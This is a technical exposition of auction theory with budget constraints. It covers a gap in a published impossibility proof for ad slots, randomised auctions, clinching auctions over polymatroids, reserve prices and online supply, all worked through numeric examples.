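1. Bidder 1 must win something. Otherwise he could buy the worse slot from bidder 2 for 1.1, and both would gain.
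2. If bidder 1 wins only the worse slot, he must pay more than 1.5 for it. If he paid 1.4, he would have 1.1 left and could offer bidder 2 the worse slot and 1 in cash for the better slot. Bidder 2 would lose nothing, while bidder 1 would get 1.2 in extra value for 1.
3. By the payment formula, the critical value for the first unit of quality is therefore more than 1.5.
4. The critical values for further units are at least as high, so the better slot costs more than 3 and both slots cost more than 4.5.
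5. To bidder 1, the three possible prizes are worth only 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6. He must win one of them, but each costs more than it is worth to him, which violates individual rationality.

Under individual rationality, the auction cannot charge a bidder who reports zero. If it paid him instead, the critical values would have to be even higher. The same reasoning gives a contradiction whenever bidder 1's value is between 1 and 1.5.

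### An auction that the proof should rule out

The price above 1.5 requires an outcome in which bidder 1 wins just the worse slot. If he never does, there is no such outcome for a swap to improve, and the critical value need not exceed 1.5. The quality he receives could jump from 0 to 2 at a report of 1. The formula would then charge him 2 for the better slot, which is worth 2.4 to him. The proof's conditions and steps do not exclude this case.

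A simple auction has exactly this jump:

- If bidder 1 reports a higher value than bidder 2, he gets as much quality as his budget allows at a price per unit equal to bidder 2's value. Bidder 2 gets the rest.
- Otherwise, bidder 2 gets both slots and bidder 1 pays nothing.
- Bidder 2 pays according to his critical values, and nothing at a report of zero.

If bidder 1 reports 1.2, the outcome depends on bidder 2's report:

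| Bidder 2 reports | Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 gets | Bidder 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.83 | Both slots | 3 × bidder 2's report | Nothing | 0 |
| Between 0.83 and 1.2 | Better slot | 2 × bidder 2's report | Worse slot | 0.83 |
| 1.2 or more | Nothing | 0 | Both slots | 3.23 |

With bidder 2's real value of 1, bidder 1 pays 2 for the better slot and gains 0.4, and bidder 2 pays 0.83 for the worse slot and gains 0.17.

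Bidder 1 has no reason to lie. His report doesn't affect the price per unit and only decides whether he buys, and he wants to buy exactly when his value is above that price. Bidder 2 never gets less quality by reporting a higher value, because bidder 1 can then afford less, and he pays according to critical values, so honesty is best for him too. If he claimed 1.2 or more in the example, he would pay 3.23 for slots worth 3 to him.

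No bidder pays more than his slots are worth to him, and no payment is negative, so the auction is individually rational and satisfies even the strong form of no positive transfers.

The outcome is also Pareto optimal. The bidders' utilities and the seller's revenue add up to the total value, so any improvement would have to raise that total. When bidder 2 has both slots, either he values quality at least as much as bidder 1, and the total is already as high as possible, or bidder 1 values it more but can't afford even the worse slot at bidder 2's value. In the second case, and whenever bidder 1 buys only part of the quality, the total could rise only if bidder 1 got more. Bidder 2 would want at least his own value for each unit, and bidder 1 doesn't have enough money left, or he would have bought more already. In the example, he has 0.5 left, and the remaining slot would cost him at least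 1.

A finite budget is enough for bidder 2. His critical values for the three units are at most 2.5/3, 2.5/2 and 2.5, so he never pays more than their sum, about 4.58. The auction therefore meets every requirement with public budgets of 2.5 and 5, even though the printed proof would rule it out.

The argument still fails if the qualities are changed. With slots of quality 5 and 1, for example, bidder 1 can buy the best combination he can afford at bidder 2's value, and the same reasoning applies if bidder 2 is rich enough. So a correct proof with two bidders has to use the limit on bidder 2's budget, but the printed proof places no condition on that budget.

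### When the rival is short of money too

This auction fails if bidder 2's budget is only 2.7, because it would sometimes charge him 3.23. But when there are only two bidders, slots with qualities 2 and 1 allow the same splits as three identical units. A bidder with three units gets both slots, a bidder with two gets the better slot, and a bidder with one gets the worse slot. The bidders' values match as well, so the clinching auction of Dobzinski and colleagues also works for the two slots, whatever the public budgets.

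With values of 1.2 and 1 and budgets of 2.5 and 2.7, the clinching auction runs like this:

| Price per unit reaches | What changes | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Bidder 1 can no longer afford three units | Bidder 2 clinches one for 0.83 and has 1.87 left |
| 0.93 | Bidder 2 can no longer afford two more units | Bidder 1 clinches one for 0.93 and has 1.57 left |
| 1 | Bidder 2 quits | Bidder 1 clinches one for 1 |

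Bidder 1 gets the better slot for 1.93, and bidder 2 gets the worse slot for 0.83. According to the printed proof, bidder 1 must pay more than 3 for the better slot.

In this auction, bidder 1 wins the worse slot alone at some reports. If his value were 0.97, he would quit before bidder 2 and get that slot for 0.93, well below 1.5. The swap in the proof wouldn't improve this outcome, because bidder 1 would value quality less than bidder 2 does. So the proof needs a report that wins the worse slot alone and is higher than bidder 2's value.

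The steps of the proof do establish a narrower result. If bidder 1 values quality more than bidder 2 does and could afford the better slot at bidder 2's value, then no auction that meets the requirements leaves bidder 1 with only the worse slot, since that would lead to the contradiction. Both auctions above satisfy this condition.

The theorem could still be true despite these examples. It rules out only a single auction that works for every number of bidders and items, and such an auction might fail for other slot qualities or more bidders. The equivalence with three identical units fails once there are three bidders, because three units can go to three different people and two slots can't. But an impossibility for such cases needs a different proof.

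Starnberger's dissertation corrects a strict inequality in an earlier step but repeats the argument with the same gap. The abstract of the 2015 journal version by Dütting and colleagues still includes the negative result for deterministic auctions with public budgets. Starnberger's table of known results also relies on the theorem for whole items with public budgets, both for single-dimensional values and for a more general model of advertising with several keywords. The printed proof doesn't justify either entry.

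## Randomised auctions: what lotteries repair and what they cannot

A randomised auction uses coin tosses to help decide who wins and what each bidder pays. For a single good, and for items that all bidders rank alike, randomisation makes a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction possible even if budgets are private. For items with separate private values, Dütting and colleagues prove that no such auction exists, even with randomisation and public budgets. But their theorem uses a demanding version of Pareto optimality, and some truthful auctions may still be possible under a milder version.

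### In expectation or in every outcome

A randomised auction can meet a requirement in every outcome or only in expectation, meaning on average over the coin tosses. Suppose a bidder who values an item at 3 pays 1 for an even chance of winning it. He gains 0.5 on average, so the lottery is individually rational in expectation, but not in every outcome, because half the time he pays 1 and gets nothing. Similarly, an auction is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises a bidder's average utility, and truthful in every outcome if honesty would still be best for a bidder who knew the coin tosses beforehand.

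Imposing these two requirements in every outcome is stricter than imposing them in expectation, but for Pareto optimality it is the other way round. Starnberger shows this with two bidders who have no money. Bidder 1 values two items at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. The seller tosses a coin and gives both items to the winner for free. Either outcome is Pareto optimal, because the loser can't pay the winner for anything. But before the toss each bidder expects only 1.5, and both would be better off if the seller gave each of them his favourite item, worth 2. Giving everything to either bidder for certain would be Pareto optimal in expectation, but tossing a coin between these two allocations is not. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) describes the same problem for lotteries in general, where a compromise between two efficient lotteries can be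 inefficient.

*On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* gives an example with money. Bidder 1 values an item at 1 and has a budget of 1. Bidder 2 values it at 2 and has a budget of 0.5. If bidder 1 buys the item for 1, the outcome is Pareto optimal without lotteries, since bidder 2 can't afford to buy it from him. But if each bidder instead pays 0.5 for an even chance of winning the item, the seller still earns 1, bidder 1 still gains 0 on average, and bidder 2 gains 0.5 on average instead of nothing. The original sale is therefore not Pareto optimal in expectation.

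Conversely, an auction that is Pareto optimal in expectation is also Pareto optimal in every outcome, except perhaps for a set of outcomes with total probability zero. If a trade could improve outcomes that occur with positive probability, the seller could build that trade into those outcomes and leave the others unchanged. Someone's average payoff would then rise and no one's would fall, so the original auction would not have been Pareto optimal in expectation.

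### Random charges against exaggerated budgets

In the clinching auction with private budgets, a bidder can gain by exaggerating his budget. Bhattacharya and colleagues remove this lie for one divisible good by randomising the payments. They run the clinching auction on the reported values and budgets and leave the shares as they are. If a bidder reports a budget B and the clinching auction would charge him P, then he pays

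B with probability P/B, and 0 with probability 1 − P/B.

His average payment is still P. But if his real budget is smaller than B, he may be charged more than he can pay. In the model, that outcome has a utility of minus infinity, so any positive probability of it makes his expected utility minus infinity.

Suppose bidder 1 values the good at 3, bidder 2 values it at 2, and both have a budget of 1. The table shows how bidder 2 fares when he reports his value honestly but varies his reported budget. The fourth column gives his gain at the average payment, as if he could afford every charge.

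| Budget bidder 2 reports | His share | Average payment | Gain at that payment | Random charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.5 with probability 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.9 with probability 0.50 |
| 1 (true) | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 with probability 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1.2 with probability 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2 with probability 0.35 |

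Without random charges, bidder 2 would do better by claiming 2. He would pay 0.69, which he has, and gain 0.31 instead of 0.25. With random charges, he would owe 2 about a third of the time.

This only deters exaggeration, so the auction must also ensure that bidders don't gain by understating their budgets. The table is consistent with this, and Bhattacharya and colleagues prove it for any number of bidders. They compare two runs of the auction that differ only in one bidder's reported budget. If bidder 2 reports 0.5, bidder 1 starts to clinch at a price of 0.5, because above that price bidder 2 can't afford the whole good. Bidder 2 has to wait until bidder 1's remaining money has also fallen to 0.5, which happens at a price of 1.36. If bidder 2 reports 0.9, bidder 1 starts at 0.9 and bidder 2 at about 1.01. A higher report thus delays the rival's purchases and lets the bidder buy earlier,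 at lower prices. The proof relies on the fact that the bidders clinching at any moment are always those with the most money left. This fails for whole units, where bidders sometimes gain by understating their budgets.

The outcome is Pareto optimal for every result of the randomisation. If somebody holds part of the good, every bidder with a higher value has spent his whole budget in the clinching auction. For such a bidder P equals B, so he pays B with certainty and has no money left to trade with. Only bidders at the margin can face a random charge, and Bhattacharya and colleagues show that the auction can arrange the last sales so that at most one bidder does.

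Although the auction uses little randomness, its truthfulness depends on the infinite penalty for overspending. Suppose bidder 2 could cover a shortfall with a loan at 20% interest. If he claimed a budget of 1.2, he would be 0.2 short about half the time, and the interest would cost him 0.02 on average. The lie gains him almost 0.04, so he would come out ahead. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that they "crucially need" the assumption that overspending is infinitely bad. For bidders with softer budgets, they suggest requiring proof of funds, such as a bank statement, as spectrum auctions do. Bidders then cannot exaggerate their budgets, and the ordinary clinching auction of a divisible good is truthful without randomisation.

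*Optimal Auctions via the Multiplicative Weight Method* (2012) uses the same threat in auctions designed for revenue. The seller offers everything to one arbitrarily chosen buyer with a vanishingly small probability, which is enough to keep buyers from claiming more money than they have. The method also assumes that overspending is infinitely bad for a buyer.

### One winner for everything

If the good is a single indivisible item, or several indivisible units, the seller can treat each bidder's share as his chance of winning all of it. In the example, bidder 1 wins with probability 5/8 and bidder 2 with probability 3/8. Bidder 1 pays 1 whether he wins or not.

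So with probability 3/8, bidder 1 pays his whole budget and gets nothing. Charging him only when he wins would require a price of 1.6 to keep his average payment at 1, but his budget is only 1. This lottery can therefore be individually rational in expectation but not in every outcome.

Dütting and colleagues carry the method over to several items that all bidders rank alike. They use the same imaginary item as in their deterministic auction, now with a lottery whose winner gets every real item. Take the three advertisers from the previous section, who compete for two slots:

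| | Value of both slots | Budget | Chance of winning both | Payment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 1/3 | 4 with probability 0.30, otherwise 0 | 0.28 |
| Bidder 2 | 6 | 2 | 4/9 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Bidder 3 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome is Pareto optimal even if bidder 1 wins both slots, because bidders 2 and 3, who value them more, have no money left. The seller could also draw a winner for each slot separately, since the argument holds as long as every winner had some share in the clinching auction.

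This lottery allows private budgets and whole items at once, and for private budgets no deterministic auction does that.

A single winner isn't always acceptable. For example, search engines usually show an advertiser at most once on a page. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* therefore runs a clinching auction for shares of the slots, then uses the shares to set up a lottery in which no advertiser gets two slots on the same page. The auction is truthful and individually rational in expectation, and Pareto optimal both in expectation and in every outcome, but the auctioneer has to know the budgets.

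### Lotteries and shares are interchangeable

For any additive values, shares of items can be converted into chances of winning them, and vice versa. Dütting and colleagues use this to extend their impossibility theorem to lotteries.

To turn a deterministic auction of divisible items into a lottery for whole items, pick one winner for each item, with each bidder's chance equal to his share, and leave the payments as they are. Take one of the Pareto-optimal outcomes from the running example, in which bidder 1 gets item 1 and half of item 2 for 5, and bidder 2 gets the other half for 1. In the lottery, a coin decides who gets item 2:

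| | Gain if bidder 1 wins item 2 | Gain if bidder 2 wins item 2 | Average | Gain with shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 |

To go back, give each bidder his average share of every item and charge him his average payment. Write X for the bidder's random share of an item, v for its value to him and P for his random payment. Then

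average of (sum of X·v − P) = sum of (average X)·v − average P,

so his expected utility doesn't change, and neither does the seller's expected revenue. The averages exist because the payments have limits: nobody pays more than his budget, and nobody can receive more than the others' budgets add up to, or the seller would lose money. The average shares of an item add up to no more than 1, so the new outcome is feasible.

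Values must be additive for a lottery to be replaced by its average allocation without changing bidders' utilities. A bidder who values a first unit at 5 and a second at 0.5 gets 5 from one unit for certain, but only 2.75 on average from an even chance of two units or none, even though the average quantity is the same.

The equality also requires that the bidder can pay any amount the lottery may charge him. Dütting and colleagues state it for all true and reported types, but the random charges of Bhattacharya and colleagues violate it if budgets are private. When bidder 2 claims a budget of 2, he can afford his average payment of 0.69, but his average utility is minus infinity because the lottery may charge him more than his true budget. Charging bidders their average payments instead turns the auction back into the ordinary clinching auction, in which the lie gains him 0.06.

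Randomisation helps when budgets are private because it lets the auctioneer threaten a bidder who exaggerates his budget with a charge he can't afford, while keeping his average payment low. If the auctioneer already knows the budgets, bidders can't exaggerate them, so the threat has no use.

### No lottery for separate private values

Suppose now that budgets are public, that each bidder has a separate private value for each item, and that some randomised auction is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal, all in expectation. Replace its lotteries by average shares and average payments. The result is a deterministic auction of divisible items, and it inherits all three requirements:

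- Every report gives a bidder the same expected utility as before, so honesty is still best.
- No bidder's utility is negative, and the seller doesn't lose money, because these averages haven't changed either.
- If other shares and payments improved on the outcome, the seller could turn them into a lottery that improved on the original one. But the original lottery was Pareto optimal in expectation.

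The central impossibility theorem rules out any such deterministic auction, and therefore the randomised auction too, for both divisible and indivisible items.

Dütting and colleagues also require the auction to respect the public budgets in every outcome. Individual rationality already implies this, except in outcomes of probability zero. Any values a bidder reports are the true values of some possible bidder with the same budget, and that bidder's expected utility would be minus infinity if the auction charged him more than that budget with positive probability.

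In the running example, the forced shares become probabilities. Bidder 1 would have to win item 1 with certainty and item 2 half the time, and pay 5 every time, so bidder 2's lies from the central proof would also work in the lottery.

Dütting and colleagues claim that their lottery over items that all bidders rank alike is Pareto optimal in every outcome. The averaging argument shows that it is also Pareto optimal in expectation, which is a stronger property. The lottery's average shares and payments are those of the clinching auction, which are Pareto optimal for divisible items, so no other lottery improves on them.

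### How much the theorem excludes

The theorem is strong in that it covers even auctions that are truthful and individually rational only in expectation. But it assumes Pareto optimality in expectation, which is a stricter condition than Pareto optimality in every outcome.

Fiat and colleagues wanted an outcome that bidders couldn't improve by trading among themselves afterwards. In a randomised auction, that trading happens after the lottery is drawn, so Pareto optimality in every outcome captures this aim. Pareto optimality in expectation also compares the lottery with every other possible lottery. A seller may care about that comparison, but a lottery can fail it without leaving bidders any profitable trade. Combining a guarantee in expectation with one in every outcome is also common elsewhere. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024) studies rules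 for dividing goods that are truthful in expectation and fair in every outcome, because deterministic truthful rules give poor fairness guarantees even with two people.

With separate private values and public budgets, the possible combinations come out as follows:

| Truthful | Individually rational | Pareto optimal | Does an auction exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In either sense | In either sense | In expectation | No, by the theorem on lotteries |
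| In every outcome | In every outcome | In every outcome | No, by the deterministic theorems |
| In either sense | In expectation | In every outcome | Yes, if budgets are positive and values have a known limit |
| In expectation | In every outcome | In every outcome | Not settled by these theorems |

The second row follows because a randomised auction becomes deterministic once its coin tosses are fixed. If the randomised auction met every requirement for every sequence of tosses, fixing any one sequence would give a deterministic auction that the earlier theorems rule out.

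An odd but simple construction fills the third row. Suppose the auctioneer knows that the budgets are 5 and 8 and that neither bidder values the two items at more than 20 in total.

- With probability 3/4, bidder 1 pays 5 and bidder 2 pays 8, whatever they report. Bidder 1 gets every item that he values at all, and bidder 2 gets the rest.
- With probability 1/4, the seller gives bidder 1 a grant of 15 and bidder 2 a grant of 24, and then runs the VCG auction.

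When the seller collects the budgets, the outcome is Pareto optimal because nobody has any money left and bidder 1 already has everything he wants. When the seller pays the grants, bidder 1 has 20 to spend and bidder 2 has 32. No VCG charge can exceed 20, so both bidders can pay and VCG works as it would without budgets. Bidding truthfully is a best choice in both cases. The grants and the collected budgets cancel out on average (a quarter of 15 is three quarters of 5, and a quarter of 24 is three quarters of 8), so the bidders and the seller all at least break even in expectation.

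In the running example, the seller would collect 13 three times out of four and pay out a net 32 the rest of the time. No real seller would run this auction. It works because individual rationality in expectation limits the seller's losses only on average. A rule against net payments by the seller in any outcome would exclude it. The lotteries of Bhattacharya and colleagues, by contrast, never pay a bidder anything.

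**The unsettled cases.** With that rule added, the theorems leave open whether an auction can be truthful in expectation and Pareto optimal in every outcome, even if bidders may lose money in some outcomes. The central proof doesn't carry over, because it relies on bidder 1 spending exactly his budget of 5. In a lottery, he can have money left in some outcomes, as long as he then holds both items. For example, the auction could sell to him like this:

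| | Probability 1/10 | Probability 9/10 | Average share of item 2 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 reports 3 and 4 | Both items for 1 | Item 1 and a third of item 2 for 5 | 0.4 | 4.60 |
| Bidder 2 reports 3.1 and 3.95 | Both items for 1.8 | Item 1 and a third of item 2 for 5 | 0.4 | 4.68 |

These outcomes are all Pareto optimal, and bidder 1 never loses money. He doesn't gain by pretending to value item 2 less than bidder 2 does. For instance, if bidder 2 reports 3 and 4, bidder 1 gains 1.4 on average by reporting honestly, but would gain only 1 by buying item 1 alone for 3. Bidder 2's average share of item 2 is 0.6 whichever of the two values he reports for item 1, so the lie used to prove the deterministic theorem gains him nothing.

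The lottery doesn't contradict the theorem because it isn't Pareto optimal in expectation. Bidder 1 has 0.4 left on average, enough to buy another tenth of item 2. The lottery also covers only values near the running example. A complete auction would have to combine such lotteries for all values without making it profitable to lie somewhere else. That may also be impossible, but showing it would need a new proof.

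### Open cases with other kinds of values

Starnberger's 2015 table of results marks several other randomised cases as open. One is identical units with decreasing marginal values, where the theorem on lotteries does not help because a bidder's average quantity does not determine their expected utility. Another is private interest sets. With public budgets and Pareto optimality in expectation, the equivalence makes this case the same problem as deterministic auctions of divisible items with private interest sets.

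The remaining open cases in the table combine private budgets with settings where an auction for public budgets exists, such as several keywords with a limit on slots per advertiser, public interest sets, or the polymatroid supply limits of Goel and colleagues. Random charges can also deter bidders in these settings from overstating their budgets, provided that every winner pays something, but a proof that bidders never gain by understating them is still missing.

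Newer work on budgets addresses other questions and does not resolve these cases. *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints* (2026) considers a seller who wants revenue from buyers with private budgets and can offer only a limited menu. If values and budgets can be arbitrarily large, no finite menu guarantees any positive fraction of the best possible revenue. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) studies how much efficiency non-truthful auctions can lose when bidders act strategically, but it measures efficiency by liquid welfare rather than Pareto optimality.

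## Where a deterministic auction exists: one private number per bidder

When budgets are public, several settings that remain open for private budgets have a deterministic auction that is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal. In each setting, a bidder has one private number, his value per unit. The auctioneer knows everything else, including which items each bidder wants and how much the seller can supply to whom. These auctions are all versions of the clinching auction and differ in how they calculate which units the other bidders can't take.

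### Items that only some bidders want

Fiat and colleagues designed a clinching auction for public interest sets, in which a single rising price applies to all the items. They also proved that no truthful, Pareto-optimal auction exists when interest sets are private.

With identical units, the auctioneer only had to compare the other bidders' total demand with the number of units left. Here the others may have plenty of money but not want the remaining items. So at each price, for each bidder, the auctioneer looks for a way to assign every unsold item to someone who wants it and can afford it, while giving that bidder as few items as possible. If the bidder must still take an item, he clinches it at the current price.

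Suppose three bidders compete for items A, B and C:

| | Wants | Value of each item he wants | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | A | 10 | 4 |
| Bidder 2 | A, B and C | 8 | 6 |
| Bidder 3 | B and C | 3 | 5 |

| Price reaches | What changes | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bidder 2 can no longer afford three items | None, because any two bidders can still take all three items |
| 2.5 | Bidder 3 can no longer afford two items | Without bidder 2, either B or C would have no taker, so bidder 2 clinches one of them (say B) for 2.5 and has 3.5 left |
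| 3 | Bidder 3 quits | Bidder 2 can afford only one of the two remaining items, so bidder 1 clinches A for 3 and bidder 2 clinches C for 3 |

Bidder 3 doesn't want A, but he affects its price. As long as bidder 3 can take C, bidder 2 is free to spend his money on A and compete with bidder 1 for it.

The no-trade test also has to change, because two bidders who want different items can trade through a third. Suppose the auction had instead given A and B to bidder 2 and C to bidder 3. Bidder 1 could offer at most 4 for A, which bidder 2 values at 8. But bidder 3 could give C to bidder 2, bidder 2 could give A to bidder 1, and bidder 1 could pay 3.5 to bidder 3. Bidder 2 would still have two items that he wants, and the other two would gain. Fiat and colleagues call such a chain a trading path. The bidder who gains an item must value it more than the bidder who loses one values the lost item,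 and must have at least the losing bidder's value left in cash.

They prove that an outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when every item has an owner and no trading path exists. For the harder direction, they compare the outcome with any other that assigns all the items. The two differ by closed loops, which leave everyone with as many items as before, and chains, which take one item from the bidder at one end and give one to the bidder at the other. If no chain is a trading path, each bidder who gains an item can pay at most what the bidder who loses one needs as compensation, so no money is left over to make anyone better off.

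It remains to show that the auction never leaves a trading path. Suppose it did, and take the first item on the path that it sold, at a price p. It sold that item only because the other bidders couldn't take everything that was left. If the bidder at the receiving end could then have afforded one more item than he later bought, the items could have moved along the path, and the auction would not have had to make the sale. So he could not have afforded an extra item, and since he paid at least p for each item he went on to buy, he finished with at most p. The bidder at the other end paid at least p for his item, so he values it at more than p, and the receiving bidder's remaining money can't compensate him. Fiat and colleagues handle sales to bidders whose value equals the price separately.

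This argument depends on each bidder having a single value. Bidder 2 accepts the swap because A and C are worth the same to him. If they weren't, the number of items he holds would no longer determine how well off he is.

### Limits with one-for-one exchange

Goel and colleagues replaced the matchings with a geometric rule that covers many more settings. In their model, a seller has one divisible good but can supply only some combinations of quantities. A polymatroid describes these combinations by giving each group S of bidders a limit f(S) on its total quantity. Adding a bidder to a group never lowers its limit, and raises it by no more than adding him to a smaller group within it would.

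Suppose two advertising slots bring 2 clicks and 1 click a minute, and two advertisers can each have only one slot at a time. Each advertiser can get at most 2 clicks a minute, and together they can get at most 3. On a graph with one advertiser's clicks on each axis, the possible combinations form a square of side 2 with the far corner cut off by a line from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Along that line, each click one advertiser gives up frees one click for the other.

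To find what a bidder clinches, consider all the quantities that the other bidders could still get, given what they can afford. The bidder clinches the largest amount that leaves those possibilities unchanged. For a polymatroid this equals

the most that all bidders together could still take − the most that the others could still take without him.

Suppose both bidders have a budget of 1, and bidder 1 values a click at 3 and bidder 2 at 2. At a price of zero, each clinches one click, because the other can't use more than two of the three. Either could take the remaining click, so the rest is the auction of one divisible good with equal budgets. Bidder 1 gets five eighths of it and pays 1, and bidder 2 gets three eighths and pays 0.5. The seller can deliver these quantities by showing bidder 1 in the better slot five eighths of the time.

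The outcome is Pareto optimal under a modified no-trade test, which requires the seller to have supplied as much as possible. The test also requires that whenever one bidder has money left and another has a lower value, some group containing the first but not the second is already at its limit, so taking units from the second wouldn't free any for the first.

A rising price works because units can be exchanged one for one. When the first bidder quits, the auction must determine what everyone can still get, using only the fact that the others' values are higher. In a polymatroid, the order of the values is enough to find the allocation with the highest total value. With the two machines from the earlier impossibility proof, one bidder has to give up a unit to free two for the other, or the reverse, so the best allocation depends on whether one value is more than twice the other. Goel and colleagues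 do allow fixed differences between bidders. For example, if one advertiser's ad attracts twice as many clicks as another's in every slot, the price can rise at a different speed for each.

Having only one private number per bidder does not guarantee a working auction, since the machine example also has one number per bidder. But that impossibility requires two binding budgets. When only one of two bidders has a limited budget, Goel and colleagues construct an auction for any convex set of possible quantities. It follows VCG until the limited bidder's charge reaches his budget, and then treats him as if he had reported the value at which that happened. Suppose bidder 2 has a budget of 1 and a very high value, while bidder 1 has unlimited money and a value v above 1/3. Bidder 1 then gets 3 − 1/v units from the machines, which is 1 unit if v is 0.5 and 2.5 units if v is 2. His quantity rises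 with his reported value, as truthfulness requires. In the central proof, one binding budget was enough for an impossibility because the other bidder had two values to misreport.

### Several keywords, each with several slots

Fiat and colleagues' auction handles many keywords with one slot each. Goel and colleagues use polymatroids to handle many keywords with several slots of different quality. Each advertiser has one value per click, whichever keyword the click comes from, and can have at most one slot on a results page. There are so many searches that the auction can treat clicks as divisible.

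For a single keyword, a group of two advertisers can get at most the clicks of the two best slots, a group of three at most those of the three best, and so on. For several keywords, a group's limit is the sum of its limits for each keyword, counting only the members interested in that keyword. These limits again define a polymatroid.

Suppose "gold" has slots with 20 and 10 clicks a day, and "silver" has slots with 30 and 10. Bidder 1 wants gold, bidder 2 wants both, and bidder 3 wants silver.

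| Group | Most gold clicks | Most silver clicks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bidder 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bidders 1 and 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Bidders 1 and 3 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Bidders 2 and 3 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All three | 30 | 40 | 70 |

At a price of zero, bidder 1 clinches 70 − 60 = 10 clicks, bidder 2 clinches 70 − 50 = 20, and bidder 3 clinches 70 − 60 = 10. Each bidder clinches the clicks of the worst slot on every page that interests them. The auction then sells the other 30 clicks as the price rises.

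The auction usually assigns fractions of slots, which *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* turns into whole slots with the lottery mentioned earlier. In the example with two slots, bidder 1 gets five eighths of the better slot and bidder 2 gets three eighths. The auctioneer lists eight page layouts, five with bidder 1 on top and three with bidder 2 on top, and draws one at random for each page view. With more bidders, a simple list of layouts might show the same advertiser twice on a page, so the paper gives a procedure for rearranging the entries until no page repeats an advertiser. Dütting and colleagues state that no deterministic auction can sell whole slots of different quality, although their printed proof has a gap.

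If all the slots on a keyword are equally good, the auction doesn't need a lottery. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* extends Fiat and colleagues' matchings to this case, which gives a deterministic auction that sells whole slots. A trading path also must not give an advertiser a second slot on a keyword where he already has one.

Hirai and Sato (2023) extended the geometric rule to whole units in general in *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions for Indivisible Goods*. They require every group's limit to be a whole number, and they assume that at the start the remaining bidders could take the entire supply if any one bidder were left out. Each bidder then clinches a whole number of units. With n bidders and m units, the auction needs at most n × (m + 1) rounds, which is 12 for the three bidders and three items above.

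This auction sells whole units, which are not always whole slots. If two slots bring 3 clicks and 1 click, the limits allow each advertiser two clicks, but no assignment of whole slots gives each of them two. The auction therefore doesn't settle the question of slots with different quality.

### Several sellers with reserve prices

A website owner may prefer to keep a slot if the price is too low. In *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions for Two-sided Markets*, Hirai and Sato (2017) let each of several sellers set a reserve price and reduce the problem to one seller. For each real seller, they add an imaginary buyer with unlimited money who wants only that seller's goods and values them at the reserve price. Any goods the imaginary buyer wins remain unsold.

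Suppose a seller offers one divisible unit to the two bidders with values of 3 and 2 and a budget of 1 each. Without a reserve price, the seller earns 1.5. With a reserve price of 1.5, neither bidder clinches anything until the imaginary buyer quits at 1.5, and the seller earns 1.625. With a reserve price of 2.5, the seller keeps 0.6 of the unit and sells the other 0.4 to bidder 1 for 1.

The auction is truthful for buyers, nobody loses by taking part, all the buyers' money goes to the sellers, and the outcome is Pareto optimal. But in the example, a seller who would accept any price gains 0.125 by claiming a reserve price of 1.5. Hirai and Sato assume that sellers report honestly because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can meet all the requirements when both buyers and sellers are strategic, even when buyers have no budget limits. Hirai and Sato later left a two-sided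 version for whole units to future work.

### Supply that arrives over time

A search engine doesn't know in the morning how many searches the day will bring, so it has to allocate ad slots and charge for them as searches arrive. *Clinching Auctions with Online Supply* (Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2012) proves that in the clinching auction of a divisible good, no bidder's quantity or payment falls when the supply grows. The auctioneer can therefore run the auction for the supply so far and, when more arrives, run it again for the new total and allocate and charge only the difference.

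For the same two bidders, the outcome develops as follows:

| Supply so far | Bidder 1 has | Bidder 1 has paid | Bidder 2 has | Bidder 2 has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0625 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.75 |

Bidder 1 spends his whole budget on the first half unit, when the good is scarce, and then receives more than another half unit for free. Advertising systems often instead lower a bidder's bids or keep him out of some auctions as his money runs down. Goel and colleagues argue that clinching is a better model for such rules because bidders have less to gain from manipulating it.

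Goel and colleagues' result is surprising because it fails under limits on quantity, which usually cause less trouble than budgets. Suppose two bidders without budgets each want only one unit, which they value at 1 and 2. With one unit for sale, VCG sells it to the second bidder for 1. When another unit arrives, both bidders get one for free, so the auctioneer would have to refund the 1. Goel and colleagues conjecture that the result extends from identical units to several keywords and slots, provided that each arrival adds its own polymatroid of possibilities to the existing ones.

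### Limits softer than a hard budget

In 2010 Google let advertisers set a target for what they pay on average, in addition to a total budget. *Clinching Auctions Beyond Hard Budget Constraints* (Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2014) covers such limits. A bidder's maximum payment can rise with the quantity he gets, as long as each extra unit raises it by no more than the one before.

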